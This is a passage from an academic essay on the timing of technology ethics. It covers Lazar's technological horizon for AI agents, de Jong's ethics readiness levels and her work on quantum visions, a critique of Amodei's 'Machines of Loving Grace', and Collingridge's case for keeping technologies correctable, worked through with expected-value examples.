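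They also cite Katie Shilton, who found that design teams usually need a finished prototype before they can begin a Brey-style evaluation. By then the team has fixed some of the values in the design, so a method meant to help with the Collingridge dilemma runs into a small version of it.

### When anticipation is called for

De Jong notes that most of the people who devised these methods accept that early reflection can become speculative. Seth Lazar accepts this too, and in his 2025 defence of early assessment for AI he tries to say when it is worth attempting and how to limit the guesswork.

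Lazar considers three moral objections. The first is that ethicists who take powerful AI seriously lend credibility to the companies selling it. He replies that a claim about what *would* follow from a capability cannot plausibly add to hype, and that accurate descriptions of AI may now sound exaggerated. The second is that future harms distract people from present ones. He replies that whether one cause draws attention from another is an empirical question, and that future harms might be worse, which nobody can find out without examining them. The third is that ethicists think only about the worst outcomes and so give no guidance for the more likely worlds in which humanity survives but society changes permanently. He replies that this is just a bad choice of focus, and that ethicists can choose differently.

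Lazar's reply about hype is too quick. Even if an author makes every claim conditional, a journalist or investor can repeat it without the condition. Nordmann and Rip complained partly that ethical debate makes a promise look credible whatever the ethicists say. Whether it does is also an empirical question, and Lazar offers no evidence about it.

There are epistemic objections as well. Forecasters often assume that a technology's design settles its effects on society, whatever people do with it, and their record is poor. Lazar concedes much of this, and gives examples from social media and targeted advertising. But he thinks early assessment is still especially called for when four conditions hold:

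1. The technology is advancing rapidly.
2. The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be small.
3. The possible outcomes vary widely, from very good to very bad.
4. People have ways of influencing those outcomes in advance.

He argues that AI meets all four, although he calls the second contentious. The fourth helps explain how Nordmann could have been right about nanotechnology but wrong about AI. Lazar thinks ethicists had little power to shape nanotechnology, cloning or medicine beyond advising on whether to go ahead. An AI developer, by contrast, can change how a system behaves, and her expectations about its effects in the world will influence those changes. Ethicists can also suggest good uses for general-purpose models. Lazar thinks academics neglect to do this because they are in the habit of criticising.

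However, a technology could meet all four conditions while nobody had any idea what it would do. The first three are reasons to want foresight, and the fourth makes foresight useful to anyone who has it, but none of them concerns whether anyone has it.

### The technological horizon

Lazar deals with this by restricting ethicists to the "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present AI systems and institutions. If an ethicist imagines wholly hypothetical systems, she has few rules to follow and no way to influence those systems short of stopping AI research. If she imagines a different society as well, she has to forecast everything at once. So she should ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems entered roughly today's world.

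She should also stop asking what will happen overall. Lazar wants her to identify particular features of a system that would make a good or bad outcome more likely, given where people would use it. In symbols, a feature *F* is a hazard for a harm *H* if

P(*H* | *F*, present institutions) > P(*H* | no *F*, present institutions).

We can often be confident of such a comparison without knowing either number. We know that ice makes road accidents more likely, for example, though we can't say how many there will be tomorrow. The method also allows for human choice, because something can raise the probability of an outcome without making it inevitable.

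Lazar's main example is the language-model agent, an AI system that uses a large language model to reason and carries out complex tasks without direct supervision. In early 2025 he described three possible futures. Agents might stall for years because they could do impressive things but not reliably. They might come to use a computer about as well as a competent person. Or they might far surpass people at everything. By late 2026 the first looks unlikely, since agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Because all three futures extended existing technology, Lazar could ask what each would do to society without choosing between them.

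Lazar adds that large technology companies dominate the economy, and that many of them run platforms that already have considerable power over their users. An agent greatly extends what the person or company behind it can do, so if agents spread through this economy, they will tend to concentrate power further. An agent run by a platform might, for instance, choose which shops a user hears about. Lazar has found one pressure toward a world of platform-controlled agents. People can design against it, and he does not conclude that we are headed there.

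### Is transformative AI within the horizon?

The same method is harder to apply to what Lazar calls transformative AI. He defines it as AI that rapidly and radically changes more or less every sector of society, and whose unprecedented capabilities are hard to anticipate in detail. He grants that looking beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy, partly because it would usually be better to wait for more evidence. But he suspects that transformative AI is not beyond it, for three reasons:

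- Transformative AI will probably resemble present systems in its architecture, at least as much as R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, resembles OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.
- Society is fairly stable on a large scale, so we know roughly what kind of world it will enter.
- The companies now at the frontier will most likely build it, so people can influence its development today.

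Lazar's first reason does not fully support his conclusion. Someone who studied GPT-2 in 2019 could have inferred that its successors would learn from human writing and that their owners could copy them cheaply, but could not have listed what R1 would be able to do. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 many people thought real competence with language would require human-level general intelligence. They misjudged what was coming even though similar architectures were already available to them.

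The second reason has a different problem. Transformative AI may well arrive in a world like ours, but by definition it will soon change that world, including its economy and law. An ethicist can then no longer assume that institutions stay fixed, which was half of what made her analysis manageable. Lazar recognizes this problem and says that if AI will affect everything, it is riskier to hold the rest of society constant than to let it change. That seems right, but it means giving up the restriction that made the method cautious.

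He offers three ways to proceed. The least ambitious is to criticise a company's vision on its own terms. If a company says it is building a safe superintelligence, we can ask how the public would keep democratic control of it, since even a perfectly safe system could take decisions away from people. We can ask this without believing that the company will succeed.

Ethicists can also look for assumptions in existing moral and political theories that such AI would break. Many theories assume that persons have roughly equal abilities and need one another. Software agents could copy and merge themselves. If some of them counted as persons, even "one person, one vote" would become unclear, because a voter could make a thousand copies of itself before an election. Philosophers can use such cases to work out what a new theory would have to handle, without forecasting which capabilities will arrive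 or when.

The most ambitious option is to work out an ethics for the transformed society. Lazar asks for a step-by-step account of how we would get there from the present, not just a description of the result. This is useful, but as with the mind-reading scanner, the probabilities of the steps multiply, so each further step makes the whole path less likely.

### Which conditionals to study

Lazar's method avoids one of Nordmann's objections. An ethicist who says only what would follow from a capability, and recommends nothing that depends on its arriving, does not treat a possible future as if it were already here. But she has time to study only a few of the countless possible capabilities. If she spends a year on one that never arrives, Nordmann and Rip can still ask what else she might have done with that time. To choose well, she needs at least a rough forecast of which capabilities are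 coming. The technological horizon narrows her choice to plausible extensions of present systems, but someone still has to decide what counts as plausible.

So the objection now applies to the choice of topic, though it is often much weaker there. Suppose that in early 2025 an ethicist gave Lazar's three futures for agents probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. Who controls agents matters in the second and third, so her work on that question had a 70% chance of being useful. Even if she had divided the 70% wrongly between those two futures, the total would have been the same. If she had studied agents that surpass people at everything, her work would have mattered only in the third future, and she would have had to defend the 20% much more thoroughly. Ethicists can therefore rely less on forecasts by choosing questions that arise in several futures, although they can't avoid forecasts entirely.

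People who have to act on the results also need forecasts. An agent that a platform controls may concentrate power, but the platform may also be able to fix a security flaw for every user within a day. Lazar's method can identify both effects without an overall prediction. But a regulator who has to allow or forbid such agents needs to know which effect is larger, and a list of hazards and opportunities is not enough to determine that. Sometimes a simple measure avoids the problem. For example, if users can move their data and preferences to a rival's agent, they depend less on any one platform, and the platform can still fix its security flaws.

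The choice of topic is hardest to defend for transformative AI. Someone who thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving within a decade has good reason to start work on it now, while someone who puts the chance at 1% may reasonably prefer to study the agents already on sale, unless she thinks the stakes are large enough to justify the work despite the low odds. Lazar says only that the prospect is "non-trivial", and his method can't show that either estimate is wrong.

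## The case for examining visions first and consequences later

People who disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive can still read the same essay about it and ask what its author takes for granted. De Jong bases her answer to the timing problem on this kind of work. She proposes that ethicists concentrate on meaning-oriented ethics while a technology is new, examining the visions, promises and concepts that surround it. They would turn to consequences as the technology becomes concrete enough to trace them.

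### Telling a story about the future is an act

Technology assessment began in the 1960s as a way to advise politicians about the side effects of new technology. It works badly when the technology hardly exists. Armin Grunwald's response was to assess people's visions of the technology instead, and he called this vision assessment. He presented it again in October 2025 at an Amsterdam workshop, which QISS's *Visions of Quantum Technologies* (2025) describes. (QISS is the Dutch research project on quantum technology in which de Jong works.)

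In *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures*, Grunwald (2017) observes that a laboratory success in new and emerging science and technology (NEST) starts an ethical debate only when someone connects the science with a story about society. The geneticist Craig Venter, for example, presented synthetic biology as a solution to the world's energy problem. Human enhancement can appear in a story about offsetting unfair differences between people, or in one about super-humans competing for influential positions. People who have heard only the first story will probably worry about who gets access, while those who know only the second may worry about the technology itself.

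Grunwald then argues that telling such a story is an action like any other. The story's author has a goal and uses texts, films or diagrams to pursue it. The story can change what governments fund and what the public fears, even if it never comes true. We can therefore ask whether the author acted responsibly in telling it. Grunwald thinks this question avoids the Collingridge dilemma because it is about the present.

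Grunwald admits that this is still a judgement about consequences, but they are the consequences of a lecture or a book, which people can often observe within a few years. A historian can follow the nanotechnology debate from early texts such as Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture and Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), through unchallenged hope and then fear, to a time when people treated nanotechnology as fairly normal. Grunwald calls this repeated reinterpretation a hermeneutic circle, after hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. He thinks the first story has unusual influence because later speakers can change it only gradually. His own example is mixed evidence for that, since the debate's initial hope gave way to fear.

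### How to read a vision

Grunwald and Nordmann have developed this approach into hermeneutic technology assessment. In *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) say that it studies "present futures", the images of the future that people have now, rather than a "future present", a later moment that will become the present.

Grunwald's questions about a vision include which premises and norms its author left unstated, where it came from historically, how people use it in public debate and how it differs from rival visions. Mehnert (2024), in *The Futures Circle*, finds such lists overwhelming when an analyst takes on every question at once. He borrows three perspectives from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's account of narrative. The analyst looks first at the ideas already in the culture before the author began, then at how the author put the story together, and finally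 at what its audience did with it.

The idea of upgrading human beings makes most sense to people who already think of the body as a machine, and Mehnert warns that engineers may build this picture into the technology. An old image can also hide how a technology is being used. Mehnert cites Richard Barbrook, who found that from the 1950s people saw computers as machines that would one day become sentient, while real computers were helping to produce weapon systems. Nordmann and Rip made a similar complaint about mind-reading and deep-brain stimulation. Here, though, studying the vision is a way to find out what it has hidden.

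### Asking what a thing is

Meaning-oriented ethics also includes work on concepts. Jeantine Lunshof, a philosopher who has worked alongside biologists at Harvard since 2006, and Julia Rijssenbeek published a model for such work in 2024. Boettner, in *A model of Collaborative Ethics to guide translational research*, describes its four steps, which accompany a technology from idea to product:

1. **Conceptual analysis:** what is it?
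2. **Normative analysis:** does the research raise any ethical concerns?
3. **Applied ethics:** what do ethical theories imply about matters such as privacy, the use of animals or the risks to patients?
4. **Regulation and law:** how can the technology reach the real world through a new company or a licence?

Lunshof and Rijssenbeek's examples include biobots, tiny living things that scientists design on a computer and build from animal or human cells. Lunshof would determine whether they are organisms, robots or machines before asking whether it is wrong to make them. In an interview for the Wyss Institute's *Humans of the Wyss*, she says that for a project called Biostasis, she might ask what a state between life and death is. Ethical analysis should follow only if this first step shows that the research has reached an "ethical threshold".

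Lunshof and Rijssenbeek therefore call the earliest phases of development "pre-ethical". De Jong disagrees and counts their conceptual work as meaning-oriented ethics. The dispute is partly about a word, but de Jong seems to be right. If a laboratory classifies biobots as machines, its staff will probably see no reason to ask about the biobots' welfare, and so will have settled a moral question before anyone thinks the threshold has been reached.

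### A published AI vision

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) is a good subject for these methods because it is detailed and its author, Dario Amodei, has power over the technology as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He describes a world in which everything goes right with powerful AI. A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" makes 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Medicine defeats most diseases, billions of people escape poverty, and liberal democracy recovers.

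Amodei's company sells AI, and he says openly that he wants a vision to rally people. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* mentions his image of the geniuses while discussing how companies use artificial general intelligence (AGI) in their marketing. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares Amodei's essay with one by OpenAI's Sam Altman and says Amodei's works through "the simulation of scientific rigor". The paper also objects that AI companies now define desirable futures, as states have done, but without formal democratic accountability.

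The objection about accountability stands even if Amodei's predictions are correct. The charge of simulated rigour is harder to sustain, because someone with an interest in a claim can still have good reasons for it. Amodei argues that more intelligence would speed up biology because a few people make the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and because many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. A critic has to answer this argument rather than point out who made it.

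The essay also rests on assumptions about the future. Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, reports three conceptions of the future that Grunwald found in technology assessment. In the first, the future is fixed and we can only predict it. In the second, it is open and we can shape it. In the third, the past constrains it without determining it. Amodei uses something like all three. He mostly predicts when he discusses health. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and says that people will have to fight for it. At the end, he suggests that simple intuitions about fairness and autonomy were already leading humanity towards democracy and the rule of law, at least as a statistical tendency.

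Grunwald wants authors to make such assumptions explicit, and Amodei largely does. But Amodei sets aside whether and when powerful AI will be built, and assumes for the essay that it will come reasonably soon. A reader could easily conclude that nobody decides whether or when to build it, although Amodei's own company is among those deciding.

Amodei says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest, but people in poor countries appear in his account mainly as recipients of AI's benefits. Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. Those countries could accept or refuse the bargain, but Amodei gives them no part in setting its terms. He treats people who decline the benefits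 as an "opt out" problem, which he suspects will fade.

He also stretches some concepts. He lists addiction, depression, low-functioning autism and psychopathy among the problems that give people a very low quality of life, and says billions more have everyday problems that can often be interpreted as milder versions of such disorders. This would mean that a large part of humanity needs treatment. Some autistic people would reject the idea that they need a cure, much as some deaf people rejected cochlear implants.

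The word "country" is also a stretch, because a country has citizens with claims on one another, while the geniuses in the datacenter carry out tasks for whoever runs them. In his January 2026 essay on AI's risks, *The adolescence of technology*, Amodei asked readers to suppose that such a country, with perhaps 50 million inhabitants, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. The image can support hope in one essay and alarm in the other partly because it doesn't specify who governs the country.

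An ethicist could have made nearly all of these points in the week that *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared, without making a forecast. They do not show that the vision is bad, and someone who accepts them all may still want the cures. Amodei concedes that not everyone will share the essay's values, but he also finds something "blindingly obvious" about the vision, as if many attempts to imagine a good world would produce roughly the same one. One could test that by asking the people who appear in the essay only as recipients what they would imagine.

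### Ethics readiness levels

De Jong wants ethicists to move beyond visions as a technology matures and its ethics readiness rises. Higher readiness means that the technology can be scrutinized in more detail, not that it is more acceptable. People can discuss a technology's purpose and whether it fits their values when it is only an idea, and its design and likely users once there is a working prototype. De Jong proposes three ethics readiness levels, matched to the nine technology readiness levels (TRLs).

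| TRL | Ethics readiness | What people know | Suitable methods | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Low | They are unsure whether, how or when the technology will work. | Mainly meaning-oriented: vision assessment, hermeneutic technology assessment, conceptual analysis | The technology as a whole: its purposes, its assumptions and who is shaping it |
| 4–6 | Middle | They have good evidence that it can work, and growing information about devices and uses. | Outcomes-oriented methods alongside meaning-oriented ones, and hybrids of the two | Particular devices and their potential applications |
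| 7–9 | High | They can begin to observe real effects. | Mainly outcomes-oriented | Specific features, uses and impacts |

One example is the mind-reading scanner that worried ethicists in 2007. At the lowest levels, they would ask what "reading" a thought means and why anybody wants to do it. If engineers built a working prototype, ethicists would ask who might buy it and what it would reveal about the person inside. Once employers were using scanners, someone could count how often they misjudged an applicant.

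The hybrid methods in the middle row examine both how people come to see a technology and what it may do to them. One is the technological mediation approach, which Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek applied to Google Glass in 2019. They asked how Glass might affect privacy and how it was changing what people meant by privacy. De Jong recommends hybrids, and a third of her scale relies on them, but she says little about how they work.

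She presents the scheme as a rule of thumb. Ethicists may assess outcomes early if they can justify doing so, for instance because a technology is already fairly well defined, because it raises questions familiar from older debates, or because its effects could be catastrophic. Even then, they need some indication that the technology is feasible. This puts the burden of proof on the person who asks others to act on a forecast, as Nordmann wanted.

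De Jong argues for the link between the two scales but does not test it against the history of older technologies, some of which fit it badly. Radioactive waste was a foreseeable consequence of nuclear power while the technology was still immature. Halogenated hydrocarbons were mature products long before scientists recognised that they were damaging the ozone layer. Ethicists need to know how much evidence there is about a technology's effects, and technical maturity is a convenient stand-in for that.

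### Quantum computers and quantum sensors

De Jong tries her scheme on quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of matter and light at very small scales. Engineers hope to use quantum computers for calculations that ordinary computers can't do, and quantum communication to send information in new and more secure ways. Quantum sensors make more precise measurements, which could allow navigation without GPS.

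In 2025, de Jong placed computing and communication at TRL 1–3, because nobody had a scalable prototype and their viability was still uncertain. She placed sensing between the middle and the top of the scale. So for computing and communication, ethicists should mainly ask whose ideas are driving them and who will benefit. She points out that a small group of well-funded governments and corporations leads their development. For sensing, ethicists should already be studying consequences.

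She finds that they have done almost the reverse. The academic debate concentrates on computing and communication, where it tends to discuss benefits and risks, and it relatively neglects sensing. She suggests that compelling but speculative scenarios may have drawn attention away from nearer applications. (The quantum threat to encryption is one case where she thinks the stakes may justify looking at outcomes early.)

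This resembles Nordmann and Rip's complaint about nanoethics and has a similar weakness, because De Jong gives her impression of the literature but no count of papers by topic. Her placement of whole branches is also rather coarse. Companies have sold equipment for quantum key distribution, which uses quantum effects to share encryption keys, since the early 2000s, so at least one form of quantum communication is well above TRL 3. An ethicist who assigned a single level to the whole branch would postpone questions that those companies' customers could already answer.

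De Jong has since carried out the kind of study she recommends. In *Visions of Quantum Computing*, she and Grunwald examined the value-laden words and imagined applications in statements by key actors. They found four dominant visions, in which quantum computing is a contribution to the public good, a scientific tool, an economic asset or a geopolitical advantage. All four were strongly optimistic about technology, used promises to justify spending on innovation, and reflected the interests of a narrow group of powerful actors.

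At the workshop that QISS describes, the audience asked de Jong whether a method that studies visions of desirable futures leaves out critics. They concluded that negative expectations can also shape such visions. This is true of someone who fears surveillance and therefore imagines a more private network, but not of someone who thinks the technology isn't worth having at all. An analyst who wants to include that view has to look beyond the vision statements.

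*Quantum for good through a lens of technosolutionism* (de Jong and Shelley-Egan, 2026) examines Quantum for Good, an initiative based on the public-good vision. "Technosolutionism" is a pejorative name for the habit of using technology to solve essentially social problems. In a summary of the paper, QISS's *Quantum for Good. A case of technosolutionism?*, de Jong says that the initiative clearly does this, but that this alone does not make it objectionable. A technological solution becomes morally problematic when it does not suit the problem, when its promoters look for problems to fit it, or when it hides a problem's causes. If somebody proposed quantum computing as an answer to hunger, for instance, an ethicist could ask whether people go hungry because nobody can do the necessary calculation or because they can't afford food.

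### Understanding what a technology can do

In her doctoral dissertation, *Technological Understanding and Ethics Readiness of Technology*, De Jong (2026) adds a second condition to good timing, that ethicists understand the technology well enough. She defines technological understanding as the skill of recognising how to use an artefact to achieve an aim.

De Jong (2025), in *Functional Understanding Of Quantum Technology Is Essential To The Ethical Debate*, uses an example to show how much we need to understand about a technology before we can discuss its ethics. The example is a small blue device with two buttons, "read" and "write". Nobody could say much about its ethics from that description. If we learn that it is a duplicator, we still don't know what it duplicates. But once we hear that it reads the electronic data from a car key and writes them to a new key, we can discuss theft,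 lost keys and who should be allowed to buy one, even though we still know nothing about its circuits.

De Jong distinguishes three kinds of understanding. A designer has to know how a device works inside. A user has to know what happens when she operates it, as a driver knows what the pedals do. An innovator has to know what it can do and therefore what people might use it for. De Jong thinks ethicists need this third kind, functional understanding.

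Public discussion of quantum technology tends to explain how it works, which is the kind of understanding a designer needs. De Jong cites one study in which 81% of Dutch news articles about the technology explained the physics, and another in which 70% of experts' TEDx talks explained at least one quantum phenomenon. She would rather have people learn what the technology might do. Her approach makes it much easier for people who cannot follow the physics to join the debate, though harder for anyone with no idea of the technology's functions, and physicists do not qualify automatically.

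The requirement is a good one, and it can be quite demanding. For example, deleting a conversation did not delete ChatGPT's memories of it, and someone who missed this fact about the product's function could badly misjudge it. But functional understanding will not always be enough for the early work that de Jong recommends. At TRL 1–3, an ethicist can learn what a device is meant to do, but she needs the physics or a physicist's help to know whether anyone can build it.

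### Judging visions without foresight

One objection to vision assessment is that it seems to require something close to the forecasting it was meant to spare ethicists. De Jong says that ethicists must also assess the quality of the claims in a vision, including whether the technology is feasible and whether people could use it and would want it. Grunwald raises much the same worry about his own proposal. He says that hermeneutic work frees the analyst from assumptions about how plausible a future is, but then asks whether it is sensible to discuss futures without such assumptions, and whether the Collingridge dilemma has merely moved elsewhere.

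Much of the work survives this objection. Participants in the QISS workshop agreed that even highly implausible visions are worth studying, because they reveal what people now value and expect. Ethicists can also choose which visions to study by their influence, such as how much public money they attract, which is easier to find out than whether they will come true. Grunwald points out elsewhere that we can intervene only in the present, never in the future. He thinks visions matter because people use them to decide what to do now.

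When plausibility does matter, the ethicist can ask the more modest question of whether the author has given good reasons. Amodei says major biological discoveries often came late and infers that greater intelligence would have brought them sooner. But he also says lack of support from the scientific community often delayed them by many years. If that was the main cause, cleverer researchers might have had the ideas earlier and still waited for funding. An ethicist can notice this gap in his argument without knowing what AI will do for biology.

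Sometimes examining the vision isn't enough. A minister who is about to spend a billion euros on quantum computing needs to know whether it is likely to work. An ethicist can tell her which promises lack support, but a well-supported promise may still fail, and she needs a forecast to estimate how likely that is.

### From criticism to design

A second objection is that this kind of criticism is of no use to the people who build the technology. An engineer may accept that a narrow group of powerful actors shapes the visions of quantum computing and still not know what to do differently in their work.

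At TRL 1–3, the important decisions may concern what to fund and what to aim for, because engineers are often not yet choosing between two versions of a product. Criticism of visions can inform those decisions. If the worry is that a few companies will control quantum computing, a public funder can require that researchers elsewhere get access to the machines. Grunwald also wants critics to propose alternative visions, so that people do not accept the first one by default.

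Visions can also influence engineers by affecting what they count as success. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that knows its user as an old friend would. Its engineers will then treat forgetting as a defect and try to remove it. If the company wants something closer to a discreet adviser, its engineers might let memories expire and have the chatbot ask before storing health information. A critic who persuades the company to change its vision therefore gives its engineers a lot of guidance about what to build.

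That example is invented, and the evidence for such effects is thin. Alleblas's dissertation on this question, *Moralized Visions and Technological Design* (2026), starts from the observation that nobody sufficiently understands how the values and ideals in visions influence design. For now, the reply describes a plausible mechanism, and a designer with a deadline will usually get more help from Brey's method.

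### Visions after deployment

De Jong expects meaning-oriented methods to become less relevant and less effective at levels 7 to 9. But people keep producing visions after a product goes on sale. Amodei published his essay when Anthropic was already selling its models. Oldenburg and Papyshev study how competing visions of AI risk shape governance decisions and regulation. They compare people who warn of catastrophe, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics who emphasise present harms. All three groups were writing about a technology already in use.

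De Jong has a partial reply. Amodei's essay is about an imagined future system far more capable than anything Anthropic was selling in 2024. If we treat that system and Anthropic's 2024 products as separate technologies, the products belong in the bottom row of her table and the future system belongs higher up, where she recommends studying visions anyway.

This doesn't cover visions of the product itself. A company can present the same chatbot as a friend, a tutor or a search tool, and users may confide in it more, or check its answers less, depending on which description they accept. Such descriptions can change for as long as people use the product. Grunwald's hermeneutic circle has no end point, so on his account, too, the work of examining visions continues after deployment.

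Ethicists have a good reason to postpone detailed work on a technology's consequences, because the evidence improves as the technology matures. They have no similar reason to stop studying visions, which are as easy to read at level 9 of de Jong's scale as at level 1. By level 9, people can also compare the promises with what happened. De Jong already says that outcomes-oriented methods should complement meaning-oriented ones in the middle of the scale, and she could extend that to the top. An ethicist with only a month to study a deployed product may still do better to measure its effects, but that is because her time is short.

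## The case for keeping the technology correctable

Forecasting and vision assessment are both ways to judge a technology better before people use it. David Collingridge expected such judgements to be wrong often, however careful people were, so he wanted technologies to be "corrigible", meaning that people can change or withdraw them cheaply and quickly once harm appears. "Correctable" is less ambiguous, because in AI safety a "corrigible" system is one that doesn't resist its operators' attempts to correct it.

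### What Collingridge recommended

Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that people make progress by finding their errors, since they can't prove themselves right in advance. Genus and Stirling describe how he turned this into advice about technology. Every decision has a "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision is mistaken, and people should prefer decisions with a low control cost. If they can't tell what the control cost will be, they should choose options with low fixed costs, because they lose less if they abandon those options.

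Collingridge also wanted technologies to be insensitive to error, meaning that people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly. A country that plans fifty small power stations can stop after the third if the design is bad, while a country that builds one enormous station finds out after it has spent the money. The small stations may produce more expensive electricity, and he accepted that flexibility often means giving up economies of scale.

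David Collingridge studied system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and listed the signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. People can check for these signs without knowing what will go wrong, which makes keeping a technology correctable an attractive aim for upstream ethics. AI is flexible in some ways and inflexible in others. A company can change a chatbot for every user in a day if it runs on the company's own servers, but the data centres behind it are large, expensive and specialised.

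Forecasts can make a technology harder to correct. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy, where planners assume high growth in demand to be safe and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks right. A company that builds data centres for predicted demand likewise has a reason to find uses for them.

Monitoring can fail too, especially when a few experts dominate a field. In the 1930s Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, produced findings that led to an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Collingridge therefore thought it healthy for experts to disagree in public and to act as advocates for different sides.

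Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the Collingridge dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. They also point out that he wanted the people a technology affects to share power over it, but didn't say how to identify them or how to give them influence over stronger interests. They add that his preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which seem to need large and rapid changes.

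His idea that each of the groups sharing power should have a veto has a further difficulty. A veto works well for stopping a technology that hasn't started, but once the technology is running, the group that profits from it can veto its withdrawal.

### When a correctable design is worth its price

Suppose a company can build an assistant in two ways. The locked-in design is worth 100 if it proves harmless and −300 if it proves harmful. The correctable design is worth only 85 if harmless, because flexibility costs 15, but −45 if harmful, because the company withdraws it in time. If *p* is the probability of harm, the expected values are:

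- Locked-in: 100(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 100 − 400*p*
- Correctable: 85(1 − *p*) − 45*p* = 85 − 130*p*

The correctable design is better when 270*p* is more than 15, or when *p* is above about 5.6%. The company only has to judge whether *p* is above this rough threshold. It doesn't need to know whether *p* is 10% or 40%, or predict in detail how the harm would happen.

It could also build nothing, which is worth 0. The locked-in design is better than that only if *p* is below 25%, while the correctable one is better up to about 65%. So correctability is a form of caution that can also justify trying something otherwise too risky.

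All of this depends on the company withdrawing the assistant in time. If the full harm occurs before anyone detects it, the company loses 300 and has also paid 15 for flexibility it couldn't use. The correctable design is then worth 85 − 400*p*, which is 15 less than the locked-in design whatever *p* is.

| Probability of harm | Locked-in | Correctable, withdrawn in time | Correctable, withdrawn too late |
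|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 84 | 81 |
| 5.6% | 78 | 78 | 63 |
| 20% | 20 | 59 | 5 |
| 50% | −100 | 20 | −115 |

Most real cases lie between the last two columns. Let *s* be the probability that the company notices a harmful assistant and withdraws it in time. The correctable design is better when *s* × *p* is above 5.6%. If the company would succeed half the time, *p* must be above 11%. If it would succeed only one time in twenty, the correctable design is never better.

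People who recommend correctability should therefore give some evidence about *s*, which varies greatly with the type of harm. Users will soon complain if an assistant books the wrong flights, but if it slowly makes them worse at thinking for themselves, it may take ten years for anyone to notice.

Withdrawal also gets harder as people come to rely on a technology. If that difficulty lowers the value of the harmful case from −45 to −200, the threshold rises from 5.6% to 13%. A design that was correctable at launch may no longer be correctable five years later, even if its code has not changed.

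The example still requires foresight, since someone has to estimate the figures. But some errors in them matter less than one might expect. If the locked-in design would actually cause a harm of 3,000, and early withdrawal would still limit the loss to 45, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. A company that underestimated the harm would therefore have a stronger reason to choose the correctable design than it realised.

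### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Waiting is another way to keep options open. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Building is irreversible, but people who leave the land alone can still build later. If they expect to learn more in the meantime, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out, even if they don't mind risk.

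Suppose the same company could delay the locked-in design by a year. The delay would reduce the design's value from 100 to 90 if it is harmless, but by then the company would know whether it is harmful and could cancel it. Waiting is worth 90(1 − *p*), which is more than launching the locked-in design now if *p* is above about 3.2%, and more than launching the correctable design whatever *p* is. But if the company learns nothing during the year, it loses a year's benefits and gains nothing from waiting.

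Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied related reasoning to technologies like generative AI in 2024. In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may cause great damage, and some sectors that adopted it may then be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

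Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected in the same year that such conclusions depend on how people learn about AI's harms. If they discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption also delays the discovery. That generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

The two models differ mainly on where the evidence comes from, and for AI both are partly right. Before anyone else has access to an AI model, a laboratory can test whether it will explain how to make a poison. But Zannettou could find out how intimate ChatGPT's memories were only by studying what it had stored about real users.

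Still, he needed only 80 of them. Gans's argument is a good reason for some early use, but a weaker one for launching a product to hundreds of millions of people at once, since later users usually teach a company less than the first few thousand did. Rare harms are an exception, because if a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 people has only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

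### New technology as a social experiment

If people can learn some things only by using a technology, its first users are taking part in an experiment, whether or not anyone calls it that. Van de Poel proposes that we treat it as one. He starts from the ethical codes for medical research on human subjects and adapts them into sixteen conditions for introducing an experimental technology. The ones that bear most directly on correctability are:

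- People have first used other reasonable means of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests.
- Someone monitors the effects, and is able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
- The people in charge contain the risks as far as they reasonably can and expand in deliberate steps.
- The set-up is flexible and avoids lock-in.
- Subjects can influence the experiment and withdraw from it.
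- Any harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, the victims receive compensation.

Van de Poel asks that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, rather than requiring informed consent from everyone affected. Nobody can identify in advance everyone a new technology will affect, and if each of them had to agree, one person could block it however much it would benefit everyone else. He also drops the usual medical requirement that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to compare them. He requires only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit.

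Most of these conditions concern how people introduce the technology, so we can check them at launch. A few are harder to meet than they look. A user who dislikes her chatbot's memory can withdraw if the company lets her turn it off, but her sister, whose illness she has described to the chatbot, can't withdraw and may never learn that she was a subject. To know whether a harm will be reversible, we also need some idea of what it is.

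There is little evidence about how well the approach works. According to Oxford University Press' textbook summary, *Chapter 13 Chapter Summary*, nobody has formally tested it, at least not in an institutionalised form.

### De Jong's objections

De Jong doubts that flexibility can replace anticipation. She argues that designers need to foresee ethical issues to make a technology flexible in the right way, so the knowledge problem remains.

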